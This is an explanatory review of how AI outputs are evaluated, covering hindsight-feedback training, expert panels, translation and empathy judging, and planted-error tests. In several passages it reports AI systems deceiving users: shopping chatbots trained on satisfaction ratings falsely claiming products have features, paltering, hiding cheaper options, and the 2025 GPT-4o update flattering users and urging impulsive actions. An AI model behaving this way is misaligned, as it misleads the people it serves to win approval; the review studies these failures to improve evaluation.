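They also tested models trained only on shopping conversations against benchmarks with answer keys, which don't depend on the simulated customer's opinion. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize fabricated answers, accuracy was 0.57 for the original Llama 3, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback and 0.58 after hindsight training. Training on immediate feedback appears to have somewhat hurt performance outside shopping conversations, while hindsight training appears to have avoided this.

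### The study with human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people through the online research platform Prolific and assigned each to one of 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, 10 people used a Llama 3 model trained on immediate feedback and 10 used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, read answers the model had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy.

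Everyone rated the service straight after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, while the others learned nothing new, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used these choices to calculate a regret rate.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
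| Immediate rating, 1–5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating, 1–5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer with only the immediate ratings would conclude that the two models were equally good. The gap of 0.05 is about a third of its standard error, so it is not evidence that either model is better. The hindsight ratings, however, differ by more than a point.

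Immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight-trained model but not for the other model. Evaluators therefore have to check immediate ratings, like rater error rates, separately for each model.

The hindsight-trained model scored higher on both the hindsight rating and true utility. The hindsight rating is not fully independent here either, because it resembles that model's training signal. True utility is more convincing because it also accounts for price, which partial hindsight mostly leaves out.

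The reported p-values are tiny, but they were calculated as if all participants were independent. People in the same scenario saw the same products and read answers prepared in advance, so 10 scenarios provide less evidence than 200 unrelated conversations would. The researchers also assigned participants their requirements, and participants had no money at stake. Someone who actually wanted the television might question the chatbot harder or be much angrier afterwards.

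### Satisfaction and misleading language

In a follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what the models trained on immediate feedback told customers. They borrow the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for the truth. They varied the listing for the cheapest item in each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, so that the feature the customer wanted was present, absent or unspecified.

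When the item lacked the feature according to the listing, Llama 3 claimed the item had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the listing didn't specify whether the item had the feature, these claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5% of cases.

These false claims might mean that training had made the model worse at reading the listing. To test this, the researchers asked the model directly, as a multiple-choice question, whether the item had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They then calculated

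Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between these beliefs and the claims the model made to customers. The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly, or always contradict them, and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting what it believed, rather than more confused about the facts. Answer probabilities are only a rough measure of belief, as they acknowledge, but the result fits the false claims.

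The researchers also counted four kinds of misleading language. After training, more than 80% of the marketplace responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. Paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and vague "weasel words" by 26.8%. The increases were only about 4–10% on two other benchmarks, one covering 100 kinds of AI assistant and the other political questions, so the marketplace figures are a poor guide to how much misleading language increases in other settings.

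Paltering was also associated with worse purchases. In a regression that controlled for the other three kinds of language, true utility was 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower after training when a response included paltering. Paltering may not have caused these losses, since a model may palter most when every honest answer would disappoint the customer.

Most of the raters were models. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the four kinds of language, and an unnamed language model classified the claims about features. The paper doesn't identify the satisfaction rater, but the trained models came from the RLHS experiments, in which a model played the customer. Human participants checked o3-mini's labels on 30 scenarios. Ten people judged each scenario for each kind of language.

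Those people hardly agreed, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels from o3-mini matched the majority's verdict 70% of the time for paltering and empty rhetoric, 83% for weasel words and 90% for unverified claims. They always matched it when at least 80% of the people agreed, but those were the clearest cases. In a second check, 300 people read o3-mini's reasoning and mostly accepted its verdicts, though seeing the reasoning first may have swayed them. The figures for paltering therefore depend on labels that people often dispute. The rise in false claims about features is better evidence, because those claims can be checked against the listing.

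### Research ideas before and after execution

A customer in the shop can learn the result within minutes, but the result of a research idea isn't known until someone does the research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. In an earlier study by the same group, expert reviewers scored the ideas without knowing where they came from and rated the AI-generated ones higher.

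The researchers chose topics they knew, and Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each of them an idea, so nobody could pick the most promising proposal. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, again unaware of where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished papers and code.

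| Score, 1–10 | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after | Difference in change | p-value for difference in change | p-value for final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 (−1.05) | 4.91 → 4.90 (−0.01) | 1.04 | 0.025 | 0.586 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 (−1.76) | 4.40 → 4.48 (+0.08) | 1.84 | 0.001 | 0.175 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 (−1.88) | 4.83 → 4.78 (−0.05) | 1.83 | 0.003 | 0.266 |
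| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 (−1.98) | 4.60 → 3.97 (−0.63) | 1.35 | 0.004 | 0.175 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more, but the final gaps are not statistically significant when each idea counts once.

The main reason is that the two effects differ in size. On excitement, AI ideas began 1.25 points ahead and finished 0.59 behind, a relative drop of 1.84 points. The final ranking depends only on the 0.59-point gap, which chance could easily produce among 43 projects of very uneven quality.

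Si and colleagues offer another explanation, that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the variation in quality between ideas. Before-and-after designs often do gain precision this way, but this one probably didn't. If the two sets of scores have the same variance s² and a correlation r, the difference between them has variance

2s²(1 − r)

which is smaller than s² only if r is above 0.5. In this study, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21. Subtracting the earlier scores therefore probably added noise, and the result was significant because the effect was so much larger.

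When every review counts as a separate data point, the human ideas' final scores are significantly higher than the AI ideas' on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall. But each project received four or five reviews, and a badly run experiment would lower all of them, so they aren't independent evidence about the idea. The tests were also one-sided, which makes a significant result easier to reach. Si and colleagues accept that they can't confirm the hypothesis they set in advance, that the final scores would differ. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

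### What the experts were judging

The first reviewers came from much the same population of researchers as the later ones and used a similar form, but they had no results to look at, so their effectiveness scores were forecasts. They gave AI ideas an average of 6.0, which the later review form describes as a noticeable improvement over existing methods in some settings. The later reviewers gave the finished projects an average of 4.1, between "mostly ineffective" and "mixed results".

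The reviewers' forecasts for human ideas averaged 4.83, close to the average result of 4.78. But the correlation between forecast and result was only 0.02, so the reviewers showed no sign of knowing which of those ideas would work. They could have come close to the average by giving most proposals a middling score. With 19 ideas, though, the correlation estimate is too rough to rule out a moderate true correlation.

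The reviewers' comments suggest what went wrong. Before execution, they often assumed the method would succeed. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." After execution, nearly all considered the results, and many noticed missing comparisons or high computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned before. The researcher carrying out one AI idea found that the data it relied on did not exist.

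Some of the AI ideas' initial appeal came from evaluation plans that were impractical to carry out. Six of the ideas proposed evaluations by human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones. One of these had received high excitement scores partly because it planned to use native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer criticized their absence. These replacements explain little of the drop, however. When Si and colleagues excluded all six ideas, the gap between AI and human ideas in how much their excitement scores changed grew slightly, from 1.84 to 1.92 points.

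Experts, too, can judge a proposal by its appearance when no result exists. They know what a good proposal looks like, and a language model can produce one that looks good even if the idea doesn't work. More time or better tools might expose some weaknesses earlier, but often no one knows whether a method beats its rivals until someone tries it.

The study doesn't show that RLHF caused the gap, because it didn't include a version of the model without that training. The scores are also weak evidence about other fields or about what newer models can propose, because all the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024.

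### Where judging by results breaks down

The obvious difficulty is having to wait for the results. Three months was enough for a short paper on prompting, but it may take decades to learn whether advice about a career or a pension was right, and by then nobody will be using the model that gave it.

One faster substitute is to check whether generated ideas resemble real research that appeared later. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes a study called HindSight that did this and found that ideas a language model had rated as more novel were less likely to have a match. This adds to the doubts about novelty ratings, but the lack of a match doesn't prove that an idea is bad, because a truly original idea might not have one either.

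Another substitute is to have software run the experiments. Real results are a better target than reviewers' impressions, but optimizing for them can still go wrong. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) cites later work by Si and colleagues in which a search guided by results from automated experiments could outperform baselines, but reinforcement learning on the same kind of results could make the ideas collapse into a narrow range.

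Results can also be ambiguous, because sound advice sometimes turns out badly and reckless advice sometimes works. This luck averages out over many cases if it affects all models equally, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Users also differ in how well they follow advice, and someone who changed jobs on a chatbot's recommendation can't observe how the old job would have gone.

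Missing outcomes cause a more systematic error. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a paper on assistants that offer help unprompted, calls this selective feedback. Users can reject a poor suggestion, but when an assistant stays silent, it gets no feedback on whether the user needed help. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a chatbot would not have been penalized for talking them out of a good purchase. An evaluator can reduce the problem by sometimes varying the advice at random and recording the probability of each choice, but only where trying out worse advice is safe and ethical.

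Even a buyer may see only part of the outcome. Liang and colleagues report a case in which the customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, but the hindsight-trained model's response wrongly presented A as the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought A, which scores 770/950, or 0.81. With partial hindsight, the customer would learn that A had adjustable racks but not that B did too, so a model can learn to hide the alternatives.

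Simulating consequences avoids the wait for real ones, but the evaluation then depends on the simulator's accuracy. Liang and colleagues argue that even if the simulator makes mistakes, the chatbot can't influence it to predict a better outcome as long as the simulator has no access to the conversation. When they used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, true utility still rose to 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model.

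But a simulator can be independent of the conversation and still be wrong. If it overrates a food supplement, every recommendation of that supplement will appear to work well, and training will make such recommendations more common. The marketplace is a weak test of this problem because the listing already contains the facts that decide whether a purchase succeeds. For health or financial advice, the simulator would have to predict what happens to people, and the evaluator would need real outcomes to check those predictions.

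When people carry out the advice, the result also depends on their skill and effort. Random assignment balances skill between the groups in principle, but with 43 researchers the balance is only rough. Those with AI ideas reported slightly more familiarity with their topic but spent an average of 94 hours on the work, compared with 113 for those with human ideas. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly identical scores for code quality and for keeping to the original idea, so there was no obvious difference in care. The shorter hours may still have weakened the results for the AI ideas, or those ideas may have taken less work.

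For any single idea, reviewers can't separate the quality of the idea from the skill of the team that carried it out. Adding more reviewers doesn't help, because they all read the same paper about the same experiments. Separating the two would require several teams to carry out each idea independently.

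## Expert panels with more time and tools

Much of what people ask language models to write has no answer key, and its consequences may take years to appear. An evaluator can still get better judgments of it from specialists who can look things up and have more time than the raters who provided the training signal. The specialists' verdicts serve as gold labels for measuring both the model and its ordinary raters.

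### Running a panel

The evaluator starts by deciding what the judges need to know. A professional translator can tell whether an English sentence means the same as the Chinese original, while an English speaker who doesn't know Chinese can only tell whether it reads well. Job titles can be misleading. Some early studies of machine translation counted people who build translation systems as experts, although they may not be able to translate professionally. The best judges of a change to software are usually the people who maintain that software.

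The judges shouldn't know which model or person produced an output, so the evaluator removes names and shuffles the order. Every output gets the same time limit, and the judges can use the same search engine, reference works and, for programs, a way to run the code. The time limit has to be long enough for careful checking. In the three minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed for a long passage, even an expert would have to accept most quotations without verifying them.

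Each judge writes down a verdict and the reasons for it before hearing anyone else's, because earlier opinions can sway even professionals. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) at Google showed professional translators a set of errors already marked in a translation and asked them to correct the marks. The researchers had added some false marks at random, on words in which three earlier annotators had found no fault. On average, the translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 25% in English–German ones. One translator left 79% unchanged.

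After the experts have given independent verdicts, the panel can settle disagreements by majority vote, by discussion or by asking another expert. The evaluator should keep the original verdicts, because agreement reached in discussion is weak evidence of how clear the case was. On questions of taste, experts may disagree without any of them being wrong. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as part of what an evaluation should measure, and cites earlier work showing that majority votes can erase real differences between annotators.

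Ordinary raters also judge the same items under their usual conditions, so that the evaluator can measure how often they approve outputs the experts judge bad.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Expert verdicts are a poor standard if the experts can't agree with each other. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading, because two raters who approve almost everything will agree most of the time without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

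κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each approve 80% of items and agree on 80%. If each approved items at random at that rate, they would both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each had approved half of the items, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

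Real figures can resemble the example. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), model judges agreed on 78% of comparisons on average, but Fleiss's kappa, a related measure for more than two raters, averaged 0.39.

On a rating scale, a disagreement between 4 and 5 matters less than one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa allows for this, usually by penalizing the square of the difference. With that choice it can be written as

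κ_w = 2s_xy/(s_x² + s_y² + (m_x − m_y)²)

where s_xy is the covariance of the two sets of scores, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and m_x and m_y are their means. Generosity therefore counts as disagreement. If a crowd ordered a set of outputs exactly as the experts did but scored each one a point higher, and both sets of scores had a standard deviation of one point, κ_w would be 0.67. An evaluator who finds a low weighted kappa should compare the averages before concluding that the groups disagree about which outputs are better.

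Some tasks are hard even for experts. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a test in which experts compared pairs of AI-generated research reports. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed 58% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.16 if they chose each side equally often. The figure is rough because there were only 10 pairs, but a majority vote among judges who agree so little is an unreliable gold label. Kappa doesn't distinguish guessing from differences in what the experts valued, which is another reason to ask them to explain their choices. Even when agreement is high, the experts can be wrong, since those who trained together may share a blind spot.

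### Separating expertise, time and tools in machine translation

A panel usually differs from ordinary raters in expertise, time and tools at once. If its verdicts differ from theirs, the evaluator doesn't know which of the three is worth paying for. Finding out requires varying one factor while holding the others fixed. The clearest attempts come from machine translation. The earliest are now dated, and they tested systems that had not learned from human approval, so they are evidence about raters rather than about RLHF.

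In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system had reached parity with professional translators on Chinese–English news. Bilingual crowd workers had rated single sentences and shown no significant preference for the human translations. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) repeated the comparison with professional translators in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*. The translators saw both versions, without knowing which was the machine's, and chose the one that better expressed the meaning of the Chinese. On single sentences, they preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, a difference that chance could explain. On whole articles, they preferred the human 52% of the time and the machine 37%, a significant difference.

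The claim of parity failed, but hiring professional translators was not enough to show this. Professionals saw no difference in accuracy between the human and machine translations until the text came with its context. One article concerned an app whose name the human translator always rendered as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Each version might pass in its own sentence, but a reader of the whole article can see that something is wrong. With context, the share of choices that favoured the human translation, leaving out ties, rose from 46% to 58%. That is a rise of about 2.5 standard errors if every rating counts as independent, but the evidence is somewhat weaker because more than one translator judged each text.

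Other professional translators judged fluency, seeing only the English. They preferred the human version even when rating one sentence at a time, so context wasn't the full explanation either.

A follow-up study, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), directly compared raters with different expertise. Two professional translators (one a native Chinese speaker, the other a native English speaker) and three language-technology researchers who were native Chinese speakers ranked translations of the same 299 sentences, with the neighbouring source sentences visible. The professionals significantly preferred the human translation to the best machine translation, but the researchers did not. On a scale computed from the rankings, the gap between the two translations was 1.05 points for the professionals and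 0.38 for the researchers. The professionals also agreed with each other more, though the difference was small (κ = 0.25 against 0.13). With two people in one group and three in the other, individual habits could account for some of these differences.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, ran a much larger test. They took ten English–German and ten Chinese–English sets of translations, some by humans and some by systems entered in the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), and had them rated in several ways. Crowd workers and professional translators both used a scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect) and could see the rest of the document, so comparing their ratings comes close to isolating the effect of expertise. A separate group of professionals marked every error they found, up to five per segment. Each major error added 5 points to the segment's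 score and most minor errors added 1, so lower scores are better, and a segment with one major mistranslation and two awkward phrases would score 7.

| English–German translation | WMT rank | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human, heavily paraphrased | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku (best machine) | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
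| OPPO | 2 | 5.03 | 3.79 | 2.25 |
| Online-A (worst machine) | 8 | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd scored the best human translation only 0.15 points higher than the professionals did, but the worst machine translation 1.53 points higher. One would expect this pattern from raters who recognize good work but miss errors. The professionals' average came from three ratings per segment and the crowd's from one, but extra ratings only reduce noise, so they can't produce a consistent gap.

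The paraphrased translation rose from last place in the original campaign to third. Linguists had reworded it as freely as they could, and Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because such translations are easier to check. On Chinese–English, a human translation rose from last of nine in the original campaign to second of ten by error score, while a system from the company DiDi fell from second to ninth. The original Chinese–English raters had a further disadvantage because they compared each output with a reference translation and never saw the Chinese.

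Having raters mark errors changed the ranking less than the choice of raters did. The professionals' simple 0–6 scores ranked the English–German systems in almost the same order as the error scores did. Error marking takes more work, but it separates systems of similar quality better and forces raters to justify a low score.

The best evidence about time comes from another part of the experiment by Riley and colleagues, in which professional translators returned to their own finished annotations for a second pass. They deleted about a tenth of their original marks, but added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German. Even people who do this work regularly had missed a lot on the first pass. After a second pass, separate groups of raters also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, which random extra marks would not have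 caused. Agreement rose from 53% to 57% on Chinese–English and from 57% to 66% on English–German.

None of these experiments compared experts who had a search engine, reference works or a way to run code with experts who didn't, so the case for such tools still rests on common sense. The closest test is a third condition in the work of Riley and colleagues, in which translators started from errors that a language model had marked. Their annotations matched the twice-checked human ones more closely than annotations made from scratch did, and took slightly less time. But some translators left false marks in place, which shows that such help can also mislead.

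The finding that humans translate better has not lasted. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviewed WMT campaigns in which experts marked errors in both the human reference and the machine output. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it came first in none of three, and the two English–German references placed sixth and ninth out of 19. Experts therefore don't simply favour human work, and an old panel verdict is a poor guide to new systems. News and literature may differ, however. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human* (2026), readers generally thought AI translations could serve as first drafts but weren't ready to publish on their own.

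### Judging empathy

Approval and quality are harder to tell apart when a reply is meant to make someone feel better. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. People wrote all the replies, so the study tests raters rather than models. Three communication specialists answered the same questions as crowd workers, on the same scales. The questions covered 21 components, such as whether the reply validated the person's emotions or gave practical advice.

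The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the latter, but its full table supports 0.33.) The crowd's average rating was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 components, which may explain some of the low kappa. For higher ratings alone to bring kappa down to 0.33, with identical rankings and equal spreads, crowd scores would have to be two standard deviations above the experts'.

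In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different..." The experts saw this as dismissing the person's feelings because it treats a personal problem as one everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but three others counted it as validation, encouragement to say more or a sign of understanding. In 48% of the conversations from this dataset that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, while no two experts split this way. This comparison is a little unfair because some conversations had as many as 11 crowd raters, and a larger group is more likely to include a dissenter.

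The comparison mostly isolates the effect of expertise, because the experts had little extra instruction and no special tools, though effort may also have differed. The three experts were co-authors of the paper, and one had trained under another, so some of their agreement may come from a shared approach.

A more basic difficulty is deciding whose judgment should count. In one dataset, the people who had asked for support rated how the replies made them feel. Crowd ratings matched theirs better than expert ratings did on six of nine components, with a median kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers and support-seekers may both inflate their ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings agree. They may be right, but if the purpose is to make a person feel understood, that person's own report is hard to overrule. Experts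 are better judges of whether a reply follows the principles of good support, so the evaluator has to choose between these criteria before choosing the panel.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a few examples with expert scores, matched the experts' median rating with a kappa of 0.60, about as well as the experts agreed with each other. This result does not carry over to every field. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had specialists and language models make the same blind comparisons of answers to doctors' questions. The models generally picked the same winner as the specialists but ordered the rest differently. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a negative average correlation with the specialists' (−0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1). Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.47. A human panel is therefore needed at least once to find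 out whether a model can replace it.

### Judging creative writing

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared how experts and general readers judged text from commercial models. Twenty-eight writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages in pairs, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own passages.

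In the first condition, the models got the same instructions and sample excerpts as the writers. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

| Condition and question | MFA-trained readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | General readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
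| Prompted, better writing | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned, closer to the author's style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Fine-tuned, better writing | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report make the preferences look stronger than they are. Each ratio divides the odds that a reader picks an AI passage by the odds that a reader picks a human one. When the reader chooses between the two, these odds are inverses, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The paper gives the percentages for the fine-tuned condition, and the same arithmetic yields those for prompting. The six- to eight-fold preference for human writing it describes is therefore about 2.5 or 2.8 to one.

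When the models were only prompted, general readers judged the AI passages better written, while the MFA readers judged them clearly worse. Training on ordinary people's preferences could explain this pattern, but the study did not test versions of the models without that training. The MFA readers also agreed with each other about quality much more (κ = 0.41) than the general readers did (κ = 0.08).

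After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin. Agreement among MFA readers on quality rose to 0.67, so their new preference doesn't seem to come from confusion. Loyalty to fellow writers can't explain it either, since that would have favored the human passages.

Prejudice against AI could still have affected the first condition, because readers may have recognized the AI's style even with names removed. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and MFA readers were less likely to choose passages with high detection scores. They may have disliked clichés, or they may have penalized passages they recognized as AI-written.

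*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment with a smaller group of 131 lay judges. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair and briefly explained their choices. By majority vote, experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, and AI writing in 62% after it was fine-tuned. These figures aren't comparable with the percentages above, because a majority vote tends to exaggerate a mild preference among individuals.

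The judges' written reasons help explain the split. Lay judges often praised a passage for being clear, well organized or easier to follow. Experts discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and how well a passage conveyed a character's inner life. The experts were applying different criteria, and neither group made an objective error like approving a broken program. A publisher who wants to know what will sell might reasonably listen to the lay judges. The passages were all short, so the results can't show whether either group would prefer a whole novel by a fine-tuned model.

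### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can have expert verdicts and still not act on them. The clearest public example is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

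The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the problem. The company called this an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

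Before release, the model went through automatic tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, tests of its behaviour, and safety checks. The results were generally good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the new reward, so this part of the check was a shared-rater evaluation.

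OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and released the update.

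By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This resembles the case for hindsight ratings, though users can stay satisfied with a false answer for as long as they believe it.

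The fuller account, published on May 2, announced changes to how OpenAI approves models:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates will have an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try the model before its release.
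- OpenAI will improve its automatic tests and A/B tests, check more closely whether models follow its published principles, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The incident shows that experienced testers can notice something that user ratings and automatic tests miss, but not how reliably they do so. OpenAI gives no figures for how many testers were uneasy, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year. If some tester had objected to each of them, one more objection would have told the company very little. The case is also public because the release went wrong, and vague worries that come to nothing usually go unreported.

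The testing also did not follow the protocol for a panel. Testers talked with the model to get a feel for it, and managers had to weigh the resulting impression against measured preferences. If the testers had compared replies from the old and new versions without knowing which was which, and recorded how often each version endorsed a bad idea, they would have had a number to set against the A/B test. But they would first have had to think of testing for sycophancy. OpenAI's promise to block releases on qualitative grounds makes a warning harder to overrule, but only the new sycophancy tests make a warning about sycophancy more likely to be specific.

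## Testing raters with planted errors and altered style

Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, but the company had no measure of how often such feelings were right. In a planted-error test, an evaluator measures raters' reliability by putting a flaw into an output and counting how often raters find it. In a style test, the evaluator changes the tone or length of an output without changing its accuracy, and measures how much the ratings change.

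### Hits, false alarms and d′

The evaluator takes outputs that experts have judged sound and makes a copy of each with one error added. Different raters see the two versions, mixed in with their ordinary work and under their usual time limit. The hit rate H is the share of flawed versions that raters reject, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound versions they reject. The human false positive rate is the share of flawed versions that raters accept, so it equals 1 − H rather than F.

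A high hit rate proves little without the false-alarm rate, because a rater who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the ability to notice errors from the readiness to object. It assumes that every output arouses some suspicion, which varies along a bell curve, and that flawed outputs arouse more of it on average. The rater objects when suspicion passes a threshold. The distance between the averages for flawed and sound outputs, in standard deviations, is

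d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. A d′ of 0 means that raters can't tell flawed outputs from sound ones.

Suppose raters reject 70% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones when the tone is plain. Then z(H) is 0.52 and z(F) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.37. The evaluator rewrites the same answers in an assertive tone, and raters now reject 50% of the flawed ones and still 20% of the sound ones. Since z(0.5) is 0, d′ falls to 0.84. If half of the answers are flawed, the share of correct verdicts falls from 75% to 65%.

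The assertive tone might instead have made raters more lenient towards all outputs. In that case, false alarms would have fallen too. With d′ still at 1.37, a hit rate of 50% corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 9%. An evaluator who shows raters only flawed outputs can't distinguish these two effects.

Raters can also be tested to see whether the theory fits them. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how well language models recognize AI-written text, varied the order of the answer options and told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. If the theory fits, both changes should move the threshold without changing d′. The study also corrects for small samples, which can easily produce rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one trial, so a rater who finds all 20 planted errors gets a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%.

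The evaluator must also decide what counts as finding an error. If any rejection counts, a rater who rejects an answer for its style gets credit for an error they never noticed. Asking raters to point out the error avoids this, but someone then has to check whether their complaint matches the planted error.

### Tone and length

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. They varied the length, the number and seriousness of factual errors, and the quality of the English, and edited the answers by hand when GPT-4 hadn't followed its instructions. For stress, one answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented combination of flute-playing and yoga.

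A crowd of 377 online workers compared the answers in pairs. So did 20 "experts", whose qualification was at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of Δ points predicts a winning share of

1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

When asked about accuracy, the crowd rated short answers with several major factual errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963. That gap predicts the correct answer would win 51% of the time. The experts rated them at 787 and 1040, which predicts 81%.

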